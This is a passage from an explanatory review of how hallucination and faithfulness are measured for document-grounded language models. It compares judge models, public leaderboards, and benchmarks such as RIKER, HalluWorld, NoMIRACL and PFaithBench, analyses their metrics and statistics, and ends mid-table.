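These scores are probably higher than the same checkers would get on ordinary errors. Yu and colleagues made their unfaithful examples by replacing the evidence with text that contradicted it, and contradictions are easy to spot. In a harder test of their own method, they added evidence that was on the right topic but incomplete. With Llama-2 and questions that require facts from more than one article, the method separated faithful answers from contradicted ones with an AUROC of 0.988, and from partially supported ones with an AUROC of 0.82.

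Agreement between a judge and human annotators can be modest. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared an automatic judge with people who checked replies sentence by sentence for contradictions. The judge caught 78% of the cases that people had marked, but people agreed with only 63% of the cases it flagged. The replies were about images, so a judge of answers about documents could do better or worse. False alarms at that rate would noticeably inflate a measured hallucination rate, while low recall would deflate it.

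Judges also disagree with each other. Levy and colleagues used GPT-5.1 for their RAGAS scores, then had Claude Opus 4.7 score 220 examples under the same instructions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.44 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and reaches 1 when two judges always agree. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the faithfulness scores shifted, but the main RAG designs stayed in the same order. Levy and colleagues conclude that such scores are good for ranking systems but only approximate as absolute values. A faithfulness score of 0.85 may therefore mean different things when it comes from different judges.

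A judge may also favor answers that it wrote. Bal and Puhan used GPT-4o-mini both to answer the questions and to judge the answers, which they acknowledge is circular. Levy and colleagues likewise used GPT-5.1 for both jobs, but had two people check a sample. If a model has learned something false about a drug, it may repeat the falsehood in an answer and then miss it when judging. Using a judge from another company reduces this risk, as does averaging the verdicts of several judges. FaithJudge, from Tamber, Bao and colleagues' *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, instead shows a language-model judge examples of hallucinations that people have annotated.

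### FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard

Claims about how faithful a model is usually come from two public leaderboards. One of them, Google's FACTS Grounding, gives a model a document and a request that calls for a long reply. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and come from fields such as finance, medicine and law, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead*. The requests include questions, summaries and rephrasing. People checked that none of them needs mathematics, so a question like the one about Harlow's total rent would probably not appear. *Google's DeepMind Aims to Fix LLMs' Lying Ways* reports that the original test had 860 public and 859 private examples. Google withholds the private ones so that developers cannot train on them.

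Google DeepMind (2024) described two requirements for a reply: it must be detailed enough to satisfy the user and accurate to the document. Judge models first disqualify replies that do not fulfill the request, then pass a remaining reply only if the document supports all of it. An evasive reply therefore fails, as does a long, helpful one with a single unsupported claim. The final score is the average over several judges.

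Version 2, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in December 2025, has better judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 15 models in their results, at 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69% to 70%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%, and OpenAI's o4-mini came last at 29.3%. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below the older GPT-5. The score combines the two requirements, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-5.1 made more unsupported claims or gave more replies that fell short of the request.

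Vectara's leaderboard dates from 2023 and tests only summaries. In late 2025 the company replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, because the best models had become hard to tell apart. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals. Vectara prompts each model to use only the passage, draw no inferences and keep the summary to at most 20% of the passage's length. HHEM then scores each summary, and the hallucination rate is the share scoring below 0.5.

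Vectara leaves refusals out of this rate, so a model could lower it by declining difficult articles. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarized, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarized at least 95%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate at the relaunch, 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. The test has no questions, so it doesn't measure how a model responds when asked for something the document lacks.

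The two leaderboards can rank the same model very differently. Gemini 3 Pro was among the top four models on FACTS Grounding but outside the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard, where it had a hallucination rate of 13.6%. Vectara's test rewards short summaries that stay close to the text, while FACTS Grounding also requires replies to be complete enough.

Failure rates are even less comparable across tests than rankings. On FACTS Grounding, GPT-4.1 failed 54% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 26%. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 11.94% for GPT-4.1 and 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both tests put Gemini ahead, but the failure rates on FACTS Grounding are about four times as high. The tests use different tasks and judges and treat incomplete replies differently, and the published totals do not show how much each difference contributes to the gap. All these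 results come from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

The table below applies the different rules to four replies to the request for the main terms of Okoye's lease, assuming the checker makes no mistakes. It also extends Vectara's rule from summaries to answers.

| Reply | Supported ÷ all claims | Uncontradicted ÷ all claims | FACTS Grounding | Vectara's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
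| "Okoye rents from Harlow, pays $1,500 and has a $250 pet deposit" | 0.67 | 1.00 | Fails: one claim unsupported | Hallucination |
| "Okoye rents from Harlow and pays $1,200" | 0.50 | 0.50 | Fails: one claim unsupported | Hallucination |
| "Ana Ruiz pays $1,200 a month" | 1.00 | 1.00 | Fails: request not met | No hallucination |
| "I can't answer that" | No claims to score | No claims to score | Fails: request not met | Left out of the rate |

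### Legal research tools and a newsroom test

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions. Because professional users care about citations as well as claims, the study graded each reply separately for correctness and for groundedness, which here means that the key statements cite sources that support them. A reply counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or if it cited a source that did not support what it said. Refusals and correct replies without a valid citation were classed as incomplete. By this definition, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions.

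The scheme gives some results on the leases that a claim ratio would not. "Okoye pays $1,500", with a citation to Ruiz's lease, is correct but counts as a hallucination because the cited lease does not support it. The same sentence with no citation counts as incomplete. RAGAS would give both versions a full score because its formula does not account for which document the reply cites. Counting incomplete replies separately also keeps a tool from looking accurate merely because it rarely gives a definite answer.

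*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on a similar task that reporters face, searching a large file of documents for a story. The researchers collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five questions, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments to detailed questions about particular court cases. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100, so there were 15 replies each from Gemini and NotebookLM and 10 from ChatGPT. One researcher read all 40 replies sentence by sentence, looking for plausible statements that the documents did not support, and graded each such statement as mild, moderate or alarming.

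Twelve of the 40 replies contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13%, or 2 replies in 15, for NotebookLM. With so few replies, chance could account for the gap, and the researchers call their findings directional. The tools also handled the documents differently, so the comparison cannot show whether NotebookLM's citations lowered its rate. Half of the individual hallucinations were moderate and 14% were alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim absent from the document it cited.

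Invented names and numbers were rare. Most of the errors were confident interpretations that went beyond the documents. The tools described an article as "written for a general audience" or a filing as meant for lawyers when nothing in the text indicated this. They also presented opinions as facts, turning a senator's view of TikTok's dangers into a statement that TikTok was dangerous. Hagar and colleagues call this second error attribution drift.

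Both errors could easily get past an automatic checker. An article rarely contradicts a description of its intended readers, so a test for contradictions would accept the description. In the senator's case, a lenient judge might count the claim that TikTok is dangerous as supported because it appears in the hearing transcript, although the transcript shows only that the senator said it. The splitting step can also drop the attribution itself. If it shortens "the senator said TikTok is dangerous" to "TikTok is dangerous", the checker judges a claim that the model didn't make.

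## How does a test built from known facts separate the kinds of error?

Most of the tests described so far start with existing documents, so a person or a model has to work out what those documents support. RIKER starts with the facts and produces documents that contain them. Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, published the method in January 2026 and used it on a larger scale in March to measure fabrication. Because every fact comes from a database, a program can mark the answers without a human annotator or a judge model. It can also keep separate scores for facts that are in the documents, facts that are not, and facts spread over several documents.

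### From a database to an answer key

The first step is to fill a database with invented facts. For each lease, the database records the landlord, tenant, dates and amounts, as well as which optional clauses the lease has and which it lacks. Names come from pools shared by all the document types. For example, one pool of sales agents supplies the agent who closed a lease, the author of a field report and the employee in a staff review. If the software made up each document separately, two people in the same department might have different managers, and a question about which manager gave the most reviews would have no sensible answer.

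Roig's software then turns the database into documents by filling in templates for leases, field reports and staff reviews. The templates vary in formality, section order and stock phrases. No language model writes any of the text, because earlier research found that smaller models are biased toward data they generated themselves.

The questions come from the same database. Some need a single entry, such as a tenant's rent. For others, a database query computes the answer, such as the total rent from one landlord's leases in a given month.

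Finally, the model answers and a program compares its replies with the key. Each question specifies the reply format, such as only a number or an answer after the words "Final answer". Names have to match exactly, numbers may have different formats, and lists may be in any order. Unlike a judge model, the program always gives the same reply the same mark, though that mark could be wrong every time. For example, if the key did not include some phrasing of "the lease doesn't say", the program would count that correct abstention as a fabrication in every run.

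With this construction, the evaluator can be certain that a fact is absent from the documents. To confirm that a real file of leases never mentions a pet deposit for Ben Okoye, somebody would have to read all of it, and could still overlook a line in a side letter. In RIKER, the database already shows that his lease has no pet clause. For questions about absent entities, the software picks names in the pool that it did not use in the documents. The expected answers, "N/A" and "Unknown", are claims about the documents, so the evaluator can mark them without the closed-world rule. Totals are also certain, because the database determines which leases exist and there can be no fourth Harlow tenant whose lease is missing from the file.

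### Twelve levels of question

RIKER has twelve levels of question in three groups. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) gives an example of each. The table below adapts those examples to the four invented leases.

| Level | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Single document** | | |
| L01 | Direct extraction | What is Ben Okoye's monthly rent? |
| L02 | Indirect extraction | How long is Okoye's lease? (It gives the start and end dates.) |
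| L03 | Optional section | What is Ana Ruiz's pet deposit? |
| L04 | Several conditions | Who was the agent for Harlow's lease with Carla Simms that began on a certain date? |
| **Aggregation** | | |
| L05 | Counting | How many leases does Harlow have? |
| L06 | Sum or average | What is the total monthly rent from Harlow's tenants? |
| L07 | Comparison | Which landlord has more leases, Harlow or Meridian? |
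| L08 | Listing | Who are Harlow's tenants? |
| L09 | Multi-hop | What is the latest end date among Harlow's leases? |
| L10 | Time period | How many leases were active in the third quarter of 2024? |
| **Probe questions** | | |
| L11 | Absent entity | What is Orla Finch's monthly rent? |
| L12 | Absent field | What is Okoye's pet deposit? |

### Four metrics

Roig computes four scores from these groups:

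- grounding accuracy = correct answers on L01–L04 ÷ all questions on L01–L04
- fabrication rate = wrong answers on L11–L12 ÷ all questions on L11–L12
- composite faithfulness score = correct answers on L01–L04 and L11–L12 ÷ all questions on those six levels
- aggregation accuracy = correct answers on L05–L10 ÷ all questions on L05–L10

Roig calls the third score "faithfulness", but it measures how many answers are correct, not whether the documents support every claim. The score leaves out aggregation questions because Roig regards errors on them as capability failures rather than hallucinations.

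These scores separate only some of the five failures in the lease example. Grounding accuracy falls by the same amount whether a model gives Okoye's rent as $1,200 or replies "not stated", so it does not distinguish misreading from over-refusal. The fabrication rate likewise combines fabrications about absent fields with those about absent entities. Anyone with the raw replies could split both scores further.

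The groups may also overlap slightly. Roig's example of an L03 question is about a pet deposit, and he notes that the answer may be "N/A". If some L03 questions have that answer, grounding accuracy partly measures abstention. The fabrication rate covers every wrong answer to a probe, which would include a reply that rambles until it hits the length limit. In January, Roig found that most models did this on fewer than 0.5% of single-document and probe questions, so the effect is probably small.

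### How the question mix changes the composite score

The composite score depends on how many probes the test contains. If G is grounding accuracy, F is the fabrication rate and w is the share of probes among the questions on the six levels, then:

composite score = (1 − w) × G + w × (1 − F)

In Roig's March results at 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B had a grounding accuracy of 89.95% and a fabrication rate of 53.04%, so it handled 46.96% of the probes correctly. With equal numbers of the two kinds of question, the composite score is (89.95 + 46.96) ÷ 2, or about 68.5%, which matches the published figure. The January test at the same length had 55 questions about present facts and 11 probes. With that mix, the March rates would give (55 × 89.95 + 11 × 46.96) ÷ 66, or about 82.8%, which is 14 points higher even though the model is no better at either task.

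The published scores for this model show the effect too. In January its composite score was 75.0%, based on a grounding accuracy of 78.0% and a fabrication rate of 39.8%. By March the composite score had fallen by more than six points, even though grounding accuracy had risen by 12 points. With equal numbers of probes and present-fact questions, the January composite score would have been 69.1%, so nearly all of the apparent fall comes from the change in the mix of questions.

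Changing the share of probes among the questions can reverse a ranking. In March, Qwen3 14B's grounding accuracy of 82.84% was lower than Llama 3.1 70B's, but Qwen fabricated on only 22.42% of the probes, so its composite score was almost 12 points higher. With January's share of probes, Llama would have scored higher, at 82.8% to Qwen's 82.0%. The two models would tie if probes made up about 19% of the questions.

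The right share of probes depends on the user. Staff who look up clauses they know to exist will seldom ask about an absent fact, while an auditor checking for missing clauses may do so often. Roig also publishes grounding accuracy and the fabrication rate separately, so readers can weight them to suit their own work.

### Eleven probes, eight times

In January, Roig tested 33 models on 110 questions at 32,000 tokens, 24 models on 301 questions at 128,000 tokens, and 11 models on 525 questions at 200,000 tokens. The shortest collection had 10 leases, 44 field reports and 56 staff reviews. Every model answered every question eight times. In March, Roig tested 35 models on three makes of hardware and at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word.

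The March study processed 172 billion tokens and the January one about 21 billion. These totals are a better guide to cost than to the amount of evidence, because more than 99% of the tokens were input. At the shortest length, a model reads about 27,000 tokens of documents and instructions for every question, then rereads the same documents for the next one.

The relevant sample size for fabrication is the number of different probes a model faced. About a tenth of the January questions were probes, so the 32,000-token test had only 11. Roig also ran ten of the models on four larger sets, each with 150 probes and 150 questions about present facts. These sets appear to have used the 32,000-token collection, because the token counts work out at about 27,500 per question, although the paper's text places them on a 128,000-token collection. The March rates at 32,000 tokens are mostly whole multiples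 of 1/1,008, which suggests about 126 probes with eight runs each.

The fabrication rates for six models differ considerably between these tests:

| Model | January, 11 probes | January, larger sets | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8% | 38.8% | 53.0% |
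| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9% | 19.9% | 7.0% |

With 11 probes, Qwen3-Next-80B looked about as prone to fabrication as Llama 3.1 70B, but in March, Llama's fabrication rate was more than seven times Qwen's.

The 88 replies produced by running 11 probes eight times are not independent. The eight replies to each probe come from the same model reading the same documents and question, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Qwen3-Next fabricated in 36 of its 88 replies (40.9%), a result it would get by fabricating every time on four probes and half the time on a fifth. Repeating the test shows how much a model's answers vary from run to run, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other probes.

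Statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective sample size. If ρ is the correlation between replies to the same probe, then:

effective sample size = 88 ÷ (1 + 7ρ)

When ρ is 0, every reply is independent and the effective size is 88. If a model always gives the same reply to the same probe, ρ is 1 and the effective size is 11. With ρ at 0.5, it is about 20.

GLM-4.5's perfect score would be good evidence (at the 95% level) that its true fabrication rate is below about 3.3% if it came from 88 independent trials, but 11 trials would only show that the rate is below about 24%. A model that always fabricates on 2.1% of probes and never on the rest would make no mistakes on a random 11 of them almost four times in five. The 0% in January and the 2.1% in the larger sets therefore don't conflict.

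Qwen3-Next's results are harder to explain. Roig attributes its 40.9% to the small number of probes, which could explain the gap between 40.9% and 19.9%. With 11 independent trials and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is about 12 points, so a result 21 points too high is unusual but not extraordinary. The small number of probes can't explain the further fall to 7%, because both later tests had well over 100.

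Something else must have changed between January and March. All the January runs used one temperature, while the March figures are for the temperature at which each model was most accurate overall. The software that runs the model can also matter. In March, DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated on 14.38% of the probes on AMD hardware and 6.35% on Nvidia hardware at the same temperature. Roig suspects that the AMD servers' software, which was about two months older, caused the difference.

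### Stability across new documents and new questions

Because software generates the documents, evaluators can replace them so that models don't benefit from having seen the old ones in training. This works only if scores on the old and new documents are comparable. Roig tested this in January by generating three more 128,000-token collections with the same settings but different random seeds, and running four models on them. Across all four collections, overall accuracy varied by about 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5, and by 2.5 points for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Granite-4-Small, the weakest of the four, varied by 6.1 points, from 33.8% to 39.9%. The top two models scored too closely to rank against each other, but the ranking was otherwise the same for every collection.

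The four larger question sets provided a second check, this time with the documents held constant. GLM-4.5's fabrication rate ranged from 1.2% to 2.7%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 37.5% to 41.3%. Qwen3-235B's varied most, from 11.2% to 18.5%, which is roughly the range chance would produce with 150 probes in each set.

These checks give good support for RIKER's overall accuracy scores and weaker support for its fabrication rates. Probes made up only a tenth of the questions in the first check, so a model could fabricate on 10% more of them and lose just one point of overall accuracy. The second check used new questions about the same documents. Neither check shows that a fabrication rate will stay the same when both the questions and the documents change, and the differences between January and March suggest that it may not.

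In the March study, Roig also compared seven models on Nvidia and AMD machines. Each model's overall accuracy differed by less than one point between the two. Fabrication rates differed by up to 2.6 points, but Qwen3-235B's rate also varied between two Nvidia servers of the same type, from 24.0% to 21.6%. A difference of two or three points in fabrication rate is therefore too small to choose a model by.

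### Limits of the synthetic documents

RIKER's documents are cleaner than most real ones. As Roig acknowledges, they have no scanning errors or inconsistent formatting, and no document contradicts another. All are in English and belong to three types of business record. Roig claims that a system that fails on these documents will fail on real ones, but that one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere. The second claim is sound, but the first is less certain because dozens of leases from the same templates may be easier to mix up than the varied papers in a real file.

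The prompt in these studies contained the whole collection, so the results don't cover errors that begin with a failed search. An evaluator could test for those by putting the same questions to a RAG system. The program also marks only short final answers, so it would probably miss an invented detail added to a correct answer.

The January and March studies covered only open-weight models. In June 2026, Lewis reported results for 91 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. At medium reasoning effort, both handled more than 98% of the probes correctly at 32,000 tokens. Lewis works at Signal65, a research firm that produced the report with Kamiwaza and had supplied servers for both of Roig's studies, so this was not an outside replication. In March, Roig had listed the lack of independent replication with other methods as a limitation.

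### HalluWorld

In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) also set the facts before they ask any questions, but they use simulated environments instead of business documents. Their test applies the reference-world definition of hallucination that Liu and colleagues proposed. It has 839 questions about small game worlds with rooms, doors, fires and floods, 350 about chess positions, and 529 about records of an AI agent working at a Linux command line. They mark the answers using fixed rules, as in RIKER.

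The questions fall into five categories, which require a model to read something directly from what it can see, remember an earlier state, predict what will happen next, recognize that it can't tell, or combine several pieces of evidence. Liu and colleagues call all these questions "probes", whereas RIKER uses the term only for questions about absent facts.

In HalluWorld, the evaluator can hide part of the world from the model. If a room contains a key but the model's character has never looked inside, the correct answer to a question about the room's contents is "can't determine". RIKER has no such cases, because a pet deposit that is missing from the lease is also missing from the database.

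HalluWorld can also include sources that conflict. In one chess test, Liu and colleagues showed models the board along with a line of notation in which two pieces had swapped places. The error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 2.0% to 6.0% for OpenAI's o3. RIKER cannot measure this kind of error because its documents never conflict.

The two tests also define hallucination differently. RIKER counts aggregation errors separately, while HalluWorld counts every false answer as a hallucination, including a wrong prediction about where a flood will spread. In the game worlds, GPT-5.5 had an overall hallucination rate of 5.0%, but its rate was 0.4% on questions about what it could see and 25.3% on questions that required it to work out causes and effects. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the model invents things.

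HalluWorld's overall hallucination rate also depends on the mix of questions. In the game worlds, Kimi K2.6 had an overall rate of 9.3% and GPT-4o had 12.6%. If each of the five categories counted equally, the rates would be 13.9% and 13.6%. The gap nearly disappears because Kimi did very badly on cause and effect, which has less weight in the published average.

Questions whose correct answer is "can't determine" are the closest to RIKER's probes. GPT-5.5 got 0.1% of them wrong in the game worlds but 23.1% in the command-line records. For Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, the error rate rose from 3.4% to 39.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that abstention is much harder in realistic settings.

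That may be right, but the two sets of questions came about in different ways. GPT-5.4 wrote and rated the command-line questions, and the researchers kept only those it rated both difficult and clearly answerable from the record. The high error rates therefore partly reflect a deliberate choice of hard questions. We can also be less certain that an answer is absent here than in the game worlds or in RIKER, because that judgment rests on a model's reading of a long record. If GPT-5.4 overlooked a clue, a model that found it and gave the right answer would get no credit.

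## Is inventing an absent fact a different failure from misreading a present one?

To answer a question about a fact that is in the document, such as Ben Okoye's rent, a model has to find the right passage and read it correctly. When the fact is absent, the model has to check every passage that might contain it, conclude that none does, and say so. It can fail at the last step after succeeding at the others. For example, it might detect that Okoye's lease has no pet clause and still reply "$250" because the question asked for an amount.

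The two failures can have the same cause. A model that mixes up tenants could give Ana Ruiz's rent as Okoye's, which is a misreading if his lease states a rent, or give her pet deposit as his, which is a fabrication if his lease doesn't mention one. Better reading should therefore prevent some fabrications as well as misreadings. It is less clear why it would stop a model from inventing a rent for Orla Finch, who has no lease.

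### Why the answer may be missing

An answer can be missing for several reasons, and the best reply depends on which one applies.

| Question | Why there is no answer | Good reply | Tempting reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Orla Finch's rent? | Absent entity: no lease mentions her | She is not in the documents | $1,100 |
| What is Okoye's pet deposit? | Absent field: his lease has no pet clause | His lease doesn't list one | $300, from Ruiz's lease |
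| How much rent does Ruiz pay Meridian? | False premise: her landlord is Harlow | She rents from Harlow, for $1,200 | $1,200 |
| What is Carla Simms's rent? | Failed search: the system didn't retrieve her lease | The retrieved text doesn't give it | $1,500, from Okoye's lease |

An absent field, unlike an absent entity, leaves the model with a near match. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of large models, describes a test question with a similar trap. The text gives 2009 figures for people who drive to work alone but only 2015 figures for people who carpool, and the question asks which group was larger in 2009. The correct answer is "unknown", but a model can easily answer wrongly by using the 2015 figure.

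When a question rests on a false premise, the documents often contain evidence against that premise. Ruiz's lease names Harlow as her landlord, so the most useful reply corrects the mistake. Answering only "$1,200" gives the right amount but leaves the user believing that Meridian receives it. A model that abstains well may still miss false premises, because catching them requires checking a detail that the user presented as settled.

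The model can't distinguish a failed search from an absent field. If Simms's lease states her rent but the system never retrieves the lease, the model should still abstain, and it should say only that the retrieved text doesn't give her rent. Saying that her lease doesn't state a rent would be false and could send the user looking for a defect in the lease.

Searches can fail often even when the collection contains the answer. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the logbooks, maintenance requests and technical documents of an X-ray facility in Illinois. On 50 test questions, the full system's answers included 70.3% of the essential facts. That share fell by 32.8% when the researchers removed the component that reorders search results by relevance and had the language model judge relevance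 instead, although the collection was the same. This measure doesn't distinguish whether the system abstained, gave an incomplete answer or fabricated something when it omitted a fact.

### Tests with unanswerable questions

If every question in a test has an answer in the text, a model can do well by picking the phrase that fits best, without ever deciding whether to answer. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that Rajpurkar and colleagues published in 2018, therefore included questions that its passages could not answer. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) reports that these questions were designed to look like answerable ones. Otherwise, a model could learn to spot them by their wording without checking the passage. CoQA and QuAC, two collections of questions asked in conversation, also include unanswerable ones.

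Thakur and colleagues took a different approach in their own test, NoMIRACL, which covers 18 languages. Native speakers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question. A search system then retrieved up to ten passages, and the annotators judged whether any of them contained the answer. For some questions, none did. For example, for "What does the AC button on a calculator stand for?", the system retrieved the article on calculators, which doesn't explain the button. These gaps arose naturally, as they would for someone using a RAG system.

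Models had to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". Thakur and colleagues reported two error rates:

- hallucination rate = "yes" replies ÷ all replies to questions without an answer
- error rate = "I don't know" replies ÷ all replies to questions with an answer

A model that always says "yes" has an error rate of zero and a hallucination rate of 100%. Llama 2 70B said "yes" to every English question that had an answer and to 97.6% of those that didn't, so a test with only answerable questions would have given it a perfect score. GPT-4 said "yes" to 42.4% of the English questions without an answer and "no" to 4.8% of those with one. Mixtral 8x7B said "yes" less often, with corresponding rates of 27.2% and 20.8%.

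All of these models are now old, so the rates matter less than the method. NoMIRACL measures only whether a model recognizes that an answer is present. The models never state the answer, so they can't misread it or invent one. The "hallucination rate" measures how often they mistakenly claim that an answer exists.

*FaithEval*, which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2024, requires models to produce answers. It has 2,400 unanswerable questions, whose texts lack a needed detail, and 1,500 questions with conflicting documents, where the model has to report the conflict instead of choosing one version. Other texts contradict common knowledge. Reviewing the results, Bang and colleagues say that models often answered the unanswerable questions wrongly and with undue confidence, and also struggled with subtle contradictions.

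Models can also invent a whole summary rather than a single fact. In *From Single to Multi*, Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarize what a set of news articles or conversations contained about a topic. When the documents had nothing on the topic, GPT-3.5-turbo still wrote a summary about 79% of the time, and GPT-4o 44% of the time. In these cases the request carried a false premise, because it implied that there was something to summarize.

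Some of these summaries may not have contained specific inventions. Belém and colleagues examined more than 700 statements from their models' summaries and found that most errors came from ignoring instructions or being too generic. A vague paragraph is less harmful than a made-up rent, but it still leads the user to think that the documents cover the topic.

### When the supplied text is not enough

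In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate failed searches from reading errors by asking whether the supplied text is enough to answer the question. They call the context sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it. The evaluator doesn't need to know the right answer, and the text may be wrong. Okoye's lease is sufficient for a question about his rent even if the $1,500 in it is a typo.

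Text on the right subject can still be insufficient to answer a question. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born, unless it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Joren and colleagues also treat "Ali lives in Paris" as insufficient for a question about which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

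The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the context was sufficient, after checking that it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then applied it to about 1,450 questions from three collections. One collection, Musique, has questions that require two to four linked facts, and the context was insufficient for 55.4% of its questions. Counting every wrong answer on Musique as a reading error would therefore include many cases where the model never received the facts it needed.

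Joren and colleagues found that the stronger models they tested (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) answered well when the context was sufficient. When it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often gave wrong answers or abstained even when the context was sufficient. This suggests that the stronger models had improved more at using evidence than at detecting when it was missing.

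Retrieved text also made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without the text to 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop was desirable because the text contained the answers to some of the questions. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient, and the researchers suspect that having any text made the models more confident.

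The models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. They could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, or fill a gap from parametric knowledge. Joren and colleagues count these answers as correct because their ideal system combines the retrieved text with the model's parametric knowledge. In document question answering where the documents are the only authority, as with the leases, many of these answers would be unfaithful.

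The researchers also showed that the decision to answer can be made outside the model that does the reading. They combined the answering model's confidence with a smaller model's judgment of whether the text was sufficient to answer the question, then withheld answers that looked risky. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, though it made no difference for Gemma on Musique. The improvement came from choosing which answers to show, as the answering model's reading was unchanged.

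### The same question with and without the evidence

Most tests use different questions for present and absent facts, so if a model does worse on absent facts, those questions may simply be harder. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with PFaithBench, a test that asks each question about two versions of a text. One version contains the evidence, and in the other the evidence is replaced, removed or blurred. A model should answer correctly from the first and abstain on the second.

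The evaluation covers 39 sets of results from open-weight models, and some models appear twice because they can run with or without written reasoning. "Over-answering" is the share of questions a model answers when the evidence is missing, and "over-abstention" is the share on which it abstains when the evidence is there. Most models over-answered more often than they over-abstained. Gemma 4 31B, for example, over-answered on 23.0% of questions and over-abstained on 7.5%.

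The pairs let us check whether a model tends to succeed at both tasks on the same questions. On questions that need several facts, Gemma 4 31B answered correctly 84.5% of the time with the evidence and abstained 61.2% of the time without it. If the two outcomes were independent, the model would do both on 51.7% of the questions (0.845 × 0.612), and it actually did both on 49.6%. On single-fact questions from SQuAD, the expected and actual figures were both 75.3%.

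In the same calculation for Llama 3.1 70B and for Qwen3.6 27B without reasoning, the actual figures are within about two points of the expected ones. For these models, reading a fact correctly barely predicts whether the model will notice when that fact is missing. This doesn't prove that the two tasks use separate mechanisms. Some questions may be difficult in both versions, while others may make a model more likely to answer in both, and these effects could cancel out.

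Zhang and colleagues also found that every model sometimes gave the original correct answer after they had removed the evidence for it, so an answer without evidence isn't always an invention. In most model families, larger models did this more often. The models most likely learned these answers in training, since many of the questions come from Wikipedia. RIKER largely rules this out because its tenants and leases are fictional.

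The same model can get better at reading evidence and worse at abstaining. When Qwen3.6 27B wrote out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy on questions with the evidence present rose from 78.5% to 81.4%. But its over-answering rate doubled, from 27.9% to 56.6%, which a test of accuracy on present facts alone would have missed.

### Grounding and fabrication in RIKER

RIKER offers the clearest comparison between two models that read about equally well. In the March results at 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air had a grounding accuracy of 91.07% and a fabrication rate of 5.75%, while Llama 3.1 70B had a grounding accuracy of 89.95% and a fabrication rate of 53.04%. Llama was almost as good at finding facts in the documents, but it was about nine times as likely to invent one that wasn't there.

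Roig concludes from such cases that grounding and fabrication resistance are "distinct, weakly correlated properties". There is good evidence that they are distinct, but the published results don't fit a weak correlation. Across the 35 models in the table, grounding accuracy and the fabrication rate have a correlation of −0.69, which most researchers would call moderate to strong. Models with higher grounding accuracy therefore tend to fabricate less.

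The result doesn't depend on a single poor model. Leaving out Llama 3.2 1B, which had a grounding accuracy of only 15%, strengthens the correlation to −0.76. Among the 21 models with a grounding accuracy of at least 88%, the correlation is −0.59. Roig's figures from the January study's larger test of ten models also give a negative correlation, −0.93. That is far from weak, although ten models are few and two of them were versions of the same one.

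The correlation is strong but leaves room for large exceptions. Squaring −0.69 gives 0.48, so differences in grounding statistically account for a little under half of the variation in fabrication across the 35 models. Twelve models had a grounding accuracy of 94% or more, and their fabrication rates ranged from 1.9% to 28.7%. A buyer choosing among those twelve by grounding accuracy alone could pick one that fabricates on more than a quarter of the probes.

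The Llama 3.1 family shows that progress on one can come with a setback on the other:

| Model | Grounding accuracy | Fabrication rate |
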